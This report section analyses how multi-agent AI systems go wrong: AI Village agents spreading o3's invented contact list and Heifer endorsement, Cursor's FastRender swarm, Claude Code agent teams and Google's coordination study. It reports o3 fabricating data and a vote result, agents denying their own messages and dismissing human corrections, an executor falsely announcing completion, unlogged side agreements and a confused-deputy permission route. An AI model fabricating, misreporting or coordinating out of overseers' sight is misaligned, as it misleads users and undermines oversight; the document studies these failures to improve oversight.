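The same process may explain o3's inventions. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, found that o3 often made up plausible placeholder data when it couldn't find real data, and later lost track of the fact that it was fake. None of the other agents had this habit.

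By the second day, an agent that wanted to check whether the list was real could have found the file, its own notes and three colleagues who were also searching. All of these came from o3's one statement, though they looked like separate pieces of evidence.

### Cascade, false consensus and drift

Reid and colleagues distinguish three ways a group of agents can go wrong together, and the Village has produced a fairly clear example of each.

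In a cascade, one agent produces a wrong output and the next accepts it as a valid input. In autumn 2025, the Village's agents emailed charities about a website they had built to check whether people were eligible for benefits. Two representatives of Heifer International separately turned the agents down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this social proof. Within tens of emails, Claude Haiku 4.5 was claiming that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and Claude Opus 4.1 was claiming that Heifer was deploying it globally. An investigator can trace these claims back to Sonnet's misreading of one polite rejection.

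False consensus occurs when agents reinforce a shared wrong conclusion and treat their agreement as evidence for it. Kozobarich describes a game in which some agents were secret saboteurs. Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was one, then denied having done so. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat. The group lost confidence in the record even though it was correct. Some agents couldn't find the message, and the agent that had first noticed it apologised for spreading unverified information.

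Drift happens when the agents' shared understanding moves away from the facts, or from what people asked for, while each agent reasons sensibly from the information it has, so there is no single error to find. When the Village's agents were brainstorming tasks for human helpers, one suggested a scavenger hunt. Others added buried time capsules, environmental sensors, QR codes and a schedule across 24 time zones, and praised each other's ideas as brilliant. o3 planned an analytics dashboard. After five minutes the project was far too big to carry out, although each addition followed reasonably from the one before.

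Reid and colleagues classify the contact list as a cascade that turned into drift. By their definition drift has no initial error, so the label doesn't fit perfectly, but it captures how the problem changed. On the first day, someone could have stopped it by correcting o3. A few days later, each agent was working from its own notes, and correcting o3 would have left three other agents still searching.

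### What researchers have measured

The Village has only one copy of each model, and Tekofsky calls its events existence proofs rather than controlled measurements. Experiments show better how common these problems are.

Kim and others found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This affects how far an overseer can trust a vote among agents. Suppose two agents each have a 90% chance of answering an easy question correctly, independently of each other. They are both wrong 1% of the time, so they agree on a wrong answer only 0.6% of the time, compared with 81% for the right answer. An overseer can trust their agreement. On a hard question, where each has a 40% chance of being right, they are both right 16% of the time and both wrong 36% of the time. They agree on a wrong answer about 22% of the time (0.36 × 0.6), so when they agree, they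 are more likely to be wrong than right. If the models also tend to fail on the same questions, their agreement is even less reliable.

Those figures assume that the agents answer separately. When agents can read each other's answers, conformity adds to the problem. Reid and colleagues cite Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), who found substantial conformity in a range of leading models, and Zhu, Zhang and others (2025), who found a strong relationship between a model's confidence in its first answer and whether it later conforms. In the Village, Gemini and Opus had not already answered the question of whether a mailing list existed, so they had little to compare with o3's answer.

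These experiments cover the Village agents' immediate switch to a wrong answer, but not the more harmful part, the four days in which they would not switch back. Reid and colleagues point out that current benchmarks also measure how readily an agent switches to a wrong answer, not how strongly it resists correction afterwards.

Kozobarich summarises an experiment that comes closer, on what its researchers call the Mandela effect. Agents joined group discussions where others presented persuasive but false evidence about checkable facts. When the researchers tested them later, the agents had adopted the false claims as memories.

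*Agents of Chaos*, another study that Kozobarich describes, put agents with tools through realistic scenarios that included suspicious messages and outside requests. In one scenario, two agents correctly rejected an attempt to manipulate them. But both had relied on the same identity signal, which an attacker might have compromised, and each took the other's agreement as a second check. An overseer who looked only at the outcome would have counted this as a success.

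### Labels and outside checks

One remedy that Reid and colleagues recommend is provenance marking, which means attaching to each shared file a record of who made it and on what evidence. For Sonnet's file, the record might have looked like this:

```
file:      RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93
made by:   Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at o3's request
source:    none
contents:  0 contacts
checked:   no
```

A file listing often shows who created a file, so the useful addition is where its contents came from. The software should fill in as much of the record as it can, because Sonnet might well have entered a false source, such as "exported from the mailing list". Notes in memory should also keep their sources, so that "o3 said this" doesn't become "this is true" when an agent shortens them.

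A label helps only if agents act on it. Opus 4.1's memory contained both Heifer's rejection and Sonnet's claim of social proof, and Opus still told charities that Heifer had validated the tool. A stricter design would restrict what agents can do with an unsourced file, for example by blocking emails to a contact list that nobody has verified.

Re-checking against an outside source works well when such a source exists. During the same project, o3 had made itself the group's leader, and people in the chat asked for a vote on whether it should stay. o3 made up a result in its own favour. Sonnet checked the count and found that nine of the 13 votes were against o3, which then gave up the position. So Sonnet didn't always defer to o3, and could correct a false claim when it had votes to count.

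The mailing list was harder because no record could show that it had never existed. Each failed search was still evidence against it. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a list exists, and a thorough search would find an existing list 80% of the time. After one failed search, the agent should be about 64% sure (0.18 / 0.28). If each further search looks somewhere new, it should be 26% sure after two failures and about 7% sure after three. A rule to refer the question to a person after three failed searches would have saved most of the eight hours.

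Checking can also distract agents from their task. In a later fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, according to Kozobarich, the agents put more effort into proving the campaign was genuine than into reaching donors.

### Why human corrections failed

The people in the chat were right, but the agents had some reason to doubt them. Anyone could post, and while some visitors helped, others sent the agents on pointless errands. A correction from a person in charge should come through a channel that visitors can't use.

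Even that may not be enough. In another incident that Kozobarich describes, agents spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist, and when people told them so, they interpreted the correction as gaslighting. They relied on their logs, which recorded that they had searched for the document and discussed whether it was real, but could not show that it had ever existed. In the sabotage game, the agents voted out another agent after a technical failure. An administrator explained the next day that the failure was real, but the agents let the vote stand, and one of them recorded in its memory that the removed agent had falsely claimed to have platform issues.

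An operator can correct the stored information directly. In June 2025, that would have meant deleting or relabelling the empty file and adding a correction to all four memories. Stopping the agents would not have been enough, because they would have read the same notes when they restarted. Putting the correction in a shared document would not have helped much either, since Village agents write many records of lessons learned and rarely reread them.

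AI Digest intervenes as little as possible because it wants to observe what the agents do. A company using agents for its own work would have less reason to wait before intervening.

### Mixed models and removing an agent

The Village already had models from three companies. Such a mix guards against shared blind spots, but here only o3 invented the list, and the others accepted it. Tekofsky attributes the spread to "sycophantic agreement". Companies across the industry commonly train models to be agreeable, so adding another company's model might not have changed much.

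AI Digest removed o3 after what Tekofsky describes as months of spreading hallucinated information. o3's memory file, on AI Digest's site, describes an entry from late November 2025 as its last planned one, more than five months after the search for the list. Removing an agent stops it from making new false claims but leaves the old ones in other agents' memories. Overseers also have to identify the right agent. The Heifer claims began with Sonnet 4.5, and o3 sent no outreach emails.

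Monitoring agents for signs of dishonesty would have missed most of this. Tekofsky's team reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent said it intended to make something up and then did so. The reasoning behind the Heifer emails contained no such statement.

Newer models are more reliable. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of inventing resources. But the sabotage game involved Opus 4.6, a much later model than any in the original group, so better models can still persuade each other to abandon correct beliefs.

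Keeping agents apart would limit the spread of errors like o3's list, but also of the useful information they share in the same chat. When the Village's agents competed to win as many computer games as possible, they announced which games they were beating, and agents that copied these choices scored higher than they would have alone. However, when AI Digest gave some of the Village's goals to a single agent, that agent was typically about as effective as the whole group, so for many tasks the simplest protection may be to use one agent.

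As a compromise, AI Digest now usually puts the most capable model from each leading developer in one chat room and the rest in another, so that weaker agents are less likely to derail stronger ones. Agents also need a person's approval before they contact anyone outside the Village, which gives staff a chance to catch a false claim before it reaches a charity. They don't need approval to reply to people who write first, so an agent could still repeat the claim to anyone who asks about it.

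## Cursor's move from equal agents to planners and workers

Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, also began with agents that had no controller but later abandoned that design. In late 2025, its engineer Wilson Lin started testing whether a large group of agents could build a web browser, FastRender, from scratch. Through trial and error, Lin moved to hybrid designs in which planners directed the work but the agents still settled some matters among themselves.

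### Why equal agents stalled

At first, every agent had the same role. As Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, each read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. An agent had to hold a lock before changing the file. Some agents held the lock for too long, didn't release it or failed while holding it, and others changed the file without it. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Carlini's lock files caused less trouble, probably because each covered one task and didn't hold up agents working on others.

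Lin then replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control. Any agent could read the file at any time, but a write failed if the file had changed since that agent last read it, much as git rejected outdated pushes in Carlini's project.

This was simpler and more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks in favor of small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a whole feature. An overseer could easily miss this problem, because a log full of small successful changes looks like progress.

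### Planners, workers and a judge

Lin's next design separated the roles. A planner set out the approach, an executor took charge of the work and assigned tasks to workers, and an independent judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to run another. This resolved many of the coordination problems, but each cycle had to wait for its slowest worker, and agents that had gone in the wrong direction often couldn't correct course until the next cycle.

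Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a later version in which the executor ran continuously and also did the planning. Lin removed the judge to keep the system simple, since the agents were fairly good at following instructions to completion. The executor now had to plan, assign tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when the work was finished. It began to announce that it had finished when it hadn't, which is the kind of error a judge is meant to catch. It also paused at random and did the workers' jobs itself.

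In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the user's whole request and writes no code. It can give part of the job to a subplanner, which can divide its part again. Each worker takes one task and works in its own copy of the code, without contacting other workers. When it finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task a single handoff note covering what it did, any concerns and any departures from its instructions.

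The workers still have to fit their changes together in the shared code, so this counts as a hybrid. Lin tried adding an integrator to check quality and resolve conflicts, but it became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers had to send their changes through it. Lin removed it and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves.

### What the browser run produced

FastRender peaked at about 2,000 agents, with roughly 300 on each machine, according to *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview with Lin (Willison, 2026). The agents ran for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Once a run had started, nobody could redirect it, and Lin could only stop it.

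Cursor announced the project on 14 January 2026. Two days later, the blogger embedding-shapes tried to compile the public code and got 34 errors. The blogger also reports checking the last 100 commits without finding one that compiled cleanly (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026).

Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, replied on the forum Hacker News that the build now worked. Lin denied that the agents had only connected existing libraries, but agreed that the agents should have written some of those components themselves. Other commenters asked whether agents or people had made the repairs. The commit history didn't make this clear, partly because more than 3,700 commits carried the generic username "root".

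Lin later explained that Cursor had tolerated errors on purpose. When every commit had to be perfect, one typo could stop the whole system as many agents rushed to fix it. When Cursor allowed some errors, they appeared and disappeared at a steady rate. Lin now recommends a separate "green" branch, where an agent regularly repairs a snapshot of the code before release. This seems sensible, but Cursor hadn't identified a working snapshot when it announced the browser, so outsiders couldn't check the result.

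The repaired version displayed real websites. Willison (2026) built it on 19 January and reported, in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, that it displayed Google's home page mostly correctly, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them.

The code's design drew more lasting criticism. A browser engineer posting as polyglotfacto argued that the part that decides when to redraw the page did not follow web standards, and that a judge agent cannot replace a human who is responsible for the code. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. The firm estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a system that scored 4. It sells the tool it used to rate the code, but the score is consistent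 with the engineer's criticism.

embedding-shapes also tried building a browser, using one agent. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that it took three days and 20,000 lines of code, and that it displays web pages without any outside Rust libraries. A person directed that agent throughout, so the result may say more about the value of human direction than about the number of agents.

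### Conflicts that workers couldn't settle

In January, Lin thought the workers could handle conflicts themselves. By July, Lin had found that they were bad at it and tended either to overwrite the other agent's change or to abandon their own (*Agent swarms and the new model economics*). Two planners could also build the same feature in different ways without detecting the overlap, or keep reversing each other's changes.

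Cursor's newer system gives merge conflicts to an agent with no stake in either change. Planners must make design decisions themselves and ensure that no design question is decided in more than one branch of the work. Agents record these decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision includes a reference to its document. The compiler checks these references. If two planners contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents.

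Lin compared the old and new systems by having both rebuild the database SQLite from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code or tests. With the same models and a four-hour limit, the new system passed 73% to 85% of a hidden test suite and the old one passed 11% to 77%, depending on the models.

The difference was greatest with the model Grok 4.5. The old system made 68,000 commits in two hours and ran into more than 70,000 conflicts before Lin paused it. One file had 7,771 conflicts and 1,173 agents working on it. That is fewer than seven conflicts per agent, so no single agent had much reason to think the file was a serious problem. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours across the whole project.

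Cursor changed many things at once, so the test can't show which change helped most. Lin suspects that review helped a lot. Some reviewers saw a worker's full transcript, others saw only its output or the code, and some ran on different models. Lin found that no single kind of reviewer caught everything, but the different kinds worked well together.

### Claude Code's agent teams

Claude Code's hybrid gives the agents more direct contact. As of October 2026, agent teams are an experimental feature that users have to switch on. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that the user's main session becomes the lead, which starts the teammates and puts tasks on a shared list. The lead can assign a task, or a teammate can claim the next free one. File locking prevents two teammates from claiming the same task, and a task stays unavailable until any tasks it depends on are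 complete.

Each teammate has its own context window and doesn't see the lead's earlier conversation. Teammates can message one another by name, and the user can message any of them directly. When a teammate stops work, the lead automatically receives its final answer. In April, Anthropic had warned that agents in a team couldn't easily share interim findings. Direct messages now let them do this. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a similar feature in its Antigravity coding tool, with named agents, a shared message board and a verifier that checks the agents' work.

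Teams use far more tokens than a single session, and Google researchers have measured a hybrid's overhead in a controlled comparison. A user can also create a team by accident, because once the feature is on, any subagent that Claude names starts as a teammate, and Claude Code doesn't ask for confirmation. The user may then think they are overseeing a lead with separate subagents when the agents can talk to each other.

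The approval step is also weaker than it sounds, because Claude Code approves a teammate's plan as soon as the teammate sends it to the lead, without the lead reviewing it. Until then, a teammate in plan mode can only read files. The real check comes later, when the user answers requests in the lead's session for permission to edit files or run commands. If the user started the lead with permission checks turned off, the teammates also run without them, and nobody reviews the plan or the actions.

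The lead can ask a teammate to shut down, but the teammate may refuse and explain why. The user can stop teammates directly from the panel that lists them.

### Agreements missing from the lead's record

Suppose a team is rebuilding a shop's website, and the plan requires customers to log in again before they pay. One teammate handles login and another handles checkout. The checkout teammate finds that the extra login breaks a test, and asks the login teammate to keep customers logged in for 30 days instead. The login teammate agrees, and both tell the lead that their tasks are complete and all tests pass.

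The lead's transcript seems complete because it shows two assignments and two successful results, but it omits the most important decision. This problem is specific to hybrids. Under strict orchestration, the checkout agent would have had to raise the question with the lead. A reviewer of a choreographed system would know that no controller had a complete record and would look elsewhere.

Responsibility is also unclear. The lead never considered a 30-day login. The login teammate accepted a colleague's request, and the checkout teammate didn't change the login code. The user told the lead to carry out the plan, but nobody said whether that included checking agreements between teammates.

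According to Willison, one agent in Cursor's browser project added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, as a temporary substitute because other agents were still writing the project's own engine. This was reasonable for the agent's own task, but it conflicted with the goal of building a browser from scratch. Lin blames the instructions, which didn't specify which libraries the agents could use. Lin corrected the problem in a later run by listing the forbidden libraries.

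An unlogged side channel is any route by which agents influence one another outside the record that overseers read. Claude Code's direct messages don't have to be one, because the user can open each teammate's transcript. But an overseer has to know that two teammates might have made an agreement, and the lead's transcript doesn't show which pair to check. With five teammates, there are ten pairs. Claude Code also stores incoming messages in the team's directory, but it deletes that directory when the session ends and keeps transcripts only for a limited time. An organisation that may need to investigate later should copy the messages and transcripts to a separate log.

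Lin logged every agent message, system action and command output with a timestamp so that engineers could replay a run. Cursor's own agents were also used to search the logs for patterns. A reviewer could use such a log to check whether a worker's handoff note left out a departure from the plan.

Shared notes should be logged, as messages are. Cursor's newer system has a Field Guide, a folder that the agents maintain themselves, and the software puts its index into every agent's context at the start. Lin reports promising early results. But a false entry could mislead every new agent without anyone sending a message, much as the empty contact list misled the AI Village. The log should record who wrote each entry and which agents received it.

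Coordinators working for different people can now make side agreements too. In September 2026, Cursor released Projects, in which one coordinator can direct thousands of subagents. Lindh explains in *Introducing Projects* that users review less as the coordinator's fixes hold up. Since November, people on the same team have been able to link their coordinators. Khandelwal gives an example in *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer*, where one person's feature reads from a database while a colleague changes its structure. Their coordinators agree on the order of work, which should prevent a conflict. But if the coordinators choose the wrong order, each person may assume that the other approved it, so both people should get a record of the agreement.

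### Which decisions go back to the controller

The controller can't review everything. Lin reports a peak of about 1,000 commits an hour for the browser. If each took one minute to check, 17 reviewers would have to work continuously to keep up. The newer system peaks at around 1,000 commits a second.

A builder therefore needs a short list of decisions that agents aren't allowed to settle themselves. It should probably include any decision that contradicts the plan, affects agents outside the conversation, expands someone's permissions or is hard to undo. On the shop's website, two teammates could agree on the name of a button, but they would have to ask the lead, and perhaps the user, how long a login should last.

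Agents may not recognise that a decision is on the list, so the software should enforce the list where possible. Claude Code supports hooks, which are scripts that run at set points and can stop a teammate from marking a task complete. A hook could reject any task that changed the login code unless the user had approved the change. The user would have to write this rule, since the automatic approval of plans doesn't protect against such changes.

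Cursor's newer system loosens one of the limits. Agents had been reluctant to touch core code even when it needed to change, so they can now make focused changes outside their own task if they leave a comment explaining why. Code that depends on the old version then fails to compile, and the agents responsible for it find the comment and adapt. This works when the compiler can detect the effects of a change, but a 30-day login would still compile, so no other agent would have a reason to read the comment.

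### The confused deputy

Direct messages can also let an agent use another agent's permissions. Suppose the identity agent can message the payment agent directly, and the refund for the gift coat should go to the buyer's card. The customer tells the identity agent that the buyer has agreed to a refund on a different card. The identity agent can look up accounts but can't move money, so it asks the payment agent to send $240 to the new card. The payment agent is allowed to pay any card, and the payment software accepts the instruction.

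Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. The deputy, here the payment agent, uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has no right to it. Neither agent exceeded its permissions. The software checked whether the payment agent was allowed to make the payment, but not whether the customer or the identity agent had the authority to order it.

One remedy is to let a request use only the permissions shared by every agent that passed it on. If P₁ is the set of actions the first agent may take, P₂ the set for the second, and so on, the request may use

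P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

Each handoff can then keep or reduce the authority, but never increase it. The identity agent has no permission to pay, so its payment request fails.

Applying this rule to every message would also block useful requests. The policy agent can't pay refunds either, but the shop still wants to pay the ones that agent approves. Those requests have to go back to an agent with the authority to pay. Suppose the shop lets the orchestrator refund up to $500 on any order. After reading the case file, the orchestrator can permit the payment agent to make one payment of $240 to the buyer's card within the next hour. The payment software checks those limits itself, so it would refuse the new card even if the customer persuaded every agent in the system.

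Claude Code has several protections against borrowed authority. It tells an agent when a message comes from another Claude session rather than from the user. A teammate can't consent on the user's behalf or get around a denied action by asking another teammate. In auto mode, where a classifier replaces many of the permission prompts, the classifier also reviews messages before delivery and treats any approval that an agent passes on as untrusted.

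But Anthropic's teammates, with one exception, start in the lead's permission mode by default rather than a narrower one, and the user can change an individual teammate's mode only after it has started. The user can limit a teammate's tools from the beginning by giving it a predefined role, but a teammate running inside the lead's terminal keeps its messaging tool even if its role forbids it. A teammate that can only read customers' bug reports could therefore still pass on a malicious instruction from one of them to a teammate that can edit the payment code. To guard against this, the user also has to limit what the editing teammate can do.

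## Google's controlled comparison of coordination designs

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tried to isolate the effect of coordination design, which Cursor's history can't do. The team, mostly at Google, gave a single agent and four kinds of multi-agent system the same tools and task prompts, and ran each with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The first version covered 180 configurations, each combining one model, one design and one benchmark. A later revision covers 260 on six benchmarks.

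The strongest models in the main tests were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Current models are much more capable, so the comparisons between designs are now more useful than the scores.

### The five designs

Kim and colleagues define each design by C, the set of links through which agents can exchange messages. In the table, n is the number of agents (excluding any orchestrator), k is the number of steps each agent takes per round, and the last column shows roughly how the number of model calls grows.

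| Design | Links | How the system reaches an answer | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | One agent does all the work | k |
| Independent | C = ∅ | Agents work separately, then the software combines their outputs | nk |
| Centralised | C = {(orchestrator, aᵢ) for every i} | An orchestrator assigns and combines work over r rounds | rnk |
| Decentralised | C = {(aᵢ, aⱼ) for every i ≠ j} | Agents debate for d rounds and settle on an answer | dnk |
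| Hybrid | The centralised links plus some between peers | Orchestrated rounds, with p rounds of peer messages | rnk + pn |

The standard teams were small. The decentralised team had three agents and debated for three rounds, while the centralised team had an orchestrator and three subagents and ran for up to five rounds.

"Decentralised" therefore has a much narrower meaning here than choreography. The agents all work on one question, and a fixed program starts and ends each round. They don't subscribe to events, claim tasks from a shared folder or decide for themselves when to act. A security pipeline on a message bus could lose an event or fall into a reactive loop, but neither can happen in a three-round debate. The study does not test choreography directly, so its results for decentralised teams can't be applied to the security pipeline or to Carlini's compiler project.

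### Large gains in finance, large losses in planning

The first four benchmarks covered financial research (Finance-Agent), finding information on the web (BrowseComp-Plus), office tasks (WorkBench) and crafting objects in the game Minecraft (PlanCraft). The table gives the single agent's average success rate and each team's change relative to it.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
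|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | 0.349 | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% | +73.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.318 | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% | See below |
| WorkBench | 0.629 | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% | See below |
| PlanCraft | 0.568 | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% | −39.1% |

The finance questions divide easily into separate parts. In one run about a merger, separate agents looked into regulation and news, company filings, and the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to explore these topics one after another and didn't cover any of them in enough depth.

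Crafting can't be divided in this way, because each action changes the inventory that the next one depends on. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks of diorite and crafting the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, a second check the inventory and a third craft the wall. The first two jobs were unnecessary, since looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

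*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) illustrates the difference with two calculations. If fixing a bug takes three steps of 100 tokens each, one agent uses 300 tokens. Giving each step to a different agent adds two handoffs, each taking 45 tokens to write up and understand, which raises the total to 390 with no benefit. But if three reviews of a supplier take eight minutes each and don't depend on one another, a team that needs two minutes for coordination finishes in 10 minutes instead of 24.

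The debating team did better than the centralised one on three of the four benchmarks, and its average success rate was slightly higher (0.477 against 0.463). A controller clearly helped on the finance questions, but even there its advantage over debate was only about two percentage points.

The hybrid's score on WorkBench is uncertain. In their main results, Kim and colleagues put it 1.2% below the single agent's, or about 0.62, but in a passage on why hybrids collapse when there are many tools, they give it as 0.21. The hybrid's overall success rate is 0.452, which appears to be the average of its scores on the four benchmarks. Since it scored 0.604 in finance and 0.346 in planning, its WorkBench and browsing scores should add up to about 0.86. A WorkBench score of 0.21 would require 0.65 on browsing, nearly twice the best score any other design achieved there, so 0.21 is almost certainly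 wrong. But a WorkBench score of 0.62 would leave only 0.24 for browsing, well below the single agent's score, and Kim and colleagues describe the more structured teams as making modest gains on that benchmark. Neither figure is a sound basis for a decision about hybrids.

The two benchmarks in the revision, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, test programming and work at a command line. Across the nine models listed, single agents solved an average of 52% of the SWE-bench tasks, and the four team designs solved between 44% and 51%. On Terminal-Bench, the independent team scored highest, at 35%, compared with 34% for the single agent. Each model attempted only 20 tasks per benchmark, so a typical score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, and these differences may be due to chance.

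### When another agent stops helping

The study's best-supported finding is that coordination helps less when a single agent is already good at the task. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents tend to make results worse once a single agent's success rate exceeds about 45%. Single agents built on better models pass this threshold on more tasks, so a team design that was worthwhile with GPT-5 may not be worthwhile today.

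They also found that coordination hurt performance more on tasks with many tools. The evidence for this is weaker, because the number of tools varies only between benchmarks, and there are just six. When the researchers accounted for this, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

The researchers used these patterns to build a statistical model that picks the best design for a task. It was right for 87% of the configurations they held back to test it, but it did worse with newer language models. It wrongly predicted that the hybrid would be best at browsing for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Debate was best for Gemini 3 Pro (50% against 44% for the centralised team), the centralised team was best for Gemini 3 Flash (48% against 40%), and the two tied for GPT-5.2. A developer who changes language models should test the designs again rather than rely on the statistical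 model.

### What coordination costs

Kim and colleagues measure overhead by how many more turns a team takes than a single agent. A turn is one round of reasoning and response.

| Measure | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | 0 | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Success per token, relative to a single agent | 100% | 63% | 35% | 32% | 20% |

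The hybrid has the most overhead because it requires both the orchestrator's rounds and the messages between peers. Its agents also misunderstood messages, clashed over tasks or lost track of shared information more often. The rate of these coordination failures was 12.4%, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams and 3.2% in decentralised ones.

Turns also grow faster than the number of agents. A curve fitted to the averages predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, though this extrapolates a long way from teams of three or four. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, so the limit on useful team size seems to depend on the model.

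According to the study, all the designs were matched for compute, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. This is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table. If every design used the same number of tokens, a hybrid with nearly the same success rate as a single agent would also have nearly the same success per token. The hybrid's score of 20% implies that it used almost five times as many tokens as the single agent. The centralised team's score implies about three times as many, not far from the nearly fourfold increase Anthropic reported for its multi-agent systems. Perhaps the researchers matched only the tokens spent on reasoning, and messages used additional tokens.

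The step limits were also unequal. A single agent could take at most ten steps. A debating team could take 27, with three agents each taking three steps in each of three rounds, and the centralised team's subagents could take 45. Some of the gain in finance may therefore come from doing more work, as with Anthropic's Research system. The losses in planning are more convincing, since the teams did worse despite being allowed more steps.

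### Why 17.2 is not a failure rate

The study's most quoted numbers are its error amplification factors: 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Google's blog post about the study, Kim and Liu (2026) present these factors under the heading "Architecture as a safety feature" and describe amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. A reader could easily conclude that an independent team fails 17 times as often as a single agent, and that adding a controller prevents three quarters of those failures.

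Neither conclusion can be right. The single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time, so it failed 53.4% of the time. A team that failed at every task would have a failure rate only 1.9 times as high:

1 / 0.534 ≈ 1.87

The team could not have failed 17.2 times as often as the single agent, because it would have had to fail 918% of the time. The best single-agent score in the two added benchmarks was 80%, on SWE-bench, and even compared with that 20% failure rate, a team could fail at most 5 times as often.

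The actual ratios of each team's failure rate to the single agent's can be calculated from the average success rates. The independent team failed 63.0% of the time, 1.18 times the single agent's rate. The ratio was 0.98 for the decentralised team, 1.01 for the centralised one and 1.03 for the hybrid. On this measure, the independent team was somewhat less reliable than the other three, which were about as reliable as one agent.

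In the first version of the paper, Kim and colleagues defined amplification as the team's error rate divided by the single agent's, but the factors they published can't be that ratio. The revision calls the ratio task-level amplification and the published factors trace-level amplification. The researchers estimated the trace-level factors by analysing the tokens in the records of runs, or traces, and the factors are meant to show how errors compound within a run. For example, an agent that repeats one wrong figure throughout its notes could produce many errors in the trace but only one failed task.

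Other results in the study also make the 17.2 hard to interpret. Independent agents can't see one another's work, so a mistake can't pass from one to the next. Their factual error rate was only 4.6% higher than a single agent's, and their rates of contradictions, numerical errors and omitted context were all within the single agents' range. The designs with communication reduced factual errors by an average of 22.7%, yet their amplification factors are all above 4. Because the factor can rise to 4.4 while errors fall, builders can't use it to estimate how many errors will reach a customer.

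Amplification was also a poor predictor of performance. In the revised analysis, it had no statistically significant effect once the other measures were included (p = 0.66). The first version had reported that amplification harmed performance more on tasks with many tools (p = 0.007), but with 260 configurations this effect was not significant either (p = 0.33). The one remaining interaction linked higher amplification to lower scores on tasks that a single agent did well (p = 0.022), but it was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing 19 effects at once.

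This doesn't prove that amplification is harmless. The researchers used the same amplification factor for a design on every benchmark. With only five values, the analysis can hardly separate the effect of amplification from the effects of the designs' other differences.

The study has better evidence that a controller can catch errors. Centralised teams contradicted themselves in 9.1% of cases, against 12.3% to 18.7% for single agents, and left out needed context in 8.3%, against 15.8% to 25.2%. Debate reduced these rates less, to 11.5% and 11.2% respectively. An overseer can reasonably expect review to help, but by much less than the headline figures suggest.

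### A simple model of checking

Banu offers a clearer way to think about what a controller adds. Suppose n workers each do one part of a job, each gets its part wrong with probability p, and any error that survives spoils the result. Without a check, the probability that the whole job fails is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a controller catches a proportion d of the errors and has them corrected, this falls to

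1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

If four workers are each wrong 5% of the time and their work is unchecked, the job fails about 18.5% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). If the controller catches three in four errors, each part is wrong 1.25% of the time, and the job fails about 4.9% of the time (1 − 0.9875⁴).

Without checks, the four-part job is therefore 3.7 times as likely to fail as one worker's part. In this model, the ratio can't exceed the number of workers, so a factor of 17.2 would need at least 18 workers. The Google study's independent teams had three. Dividing 17.2 by 4.4 gives 3.9, about what the model would predict for a controller that catches three in four errors. Banu warns against reading the published factors that way because they are averages over very different tasks.

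However, a single agent that did all four parts itself, with the same 5% chance of error on each, would also fail 18.5% of the time. The whole job is riskier than any one part because there is more to get wrong, and dividing it among agents doesn't change that.

To keep the whole job about as reliable as one worker's part, the controller must catch a larger share of errors as the team grows. With n workers, that share is roughly 1 − 1/n, which is 75% for four workers, 90% for ten and 95% for 20. But a controller with 20 reports to read may well catch a smaller share.

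This assumes that the workers' errors are independent, but they often aren't, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. If the four workers always go wrong together, the unchecked job fails only 5% of the time, because their errors no longer fall on different occasions. But a controller that looks for disagreement among the workers will never find any, and one built on the same model may make the same mistake. If the controller catches only one error in five, a job with four workers whose errors are independent fails 15.1% of the time, barely less often than with no check.

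The model also leaves out the controller's own mistakes. If the controller independently ruins 5% of jobs, for example by dividing them badly, the failure rate in the original example rises from 4.9% to 9.7%. The failures that Zhu and colleagues traced to orchestrators suggest this risk is not minor.

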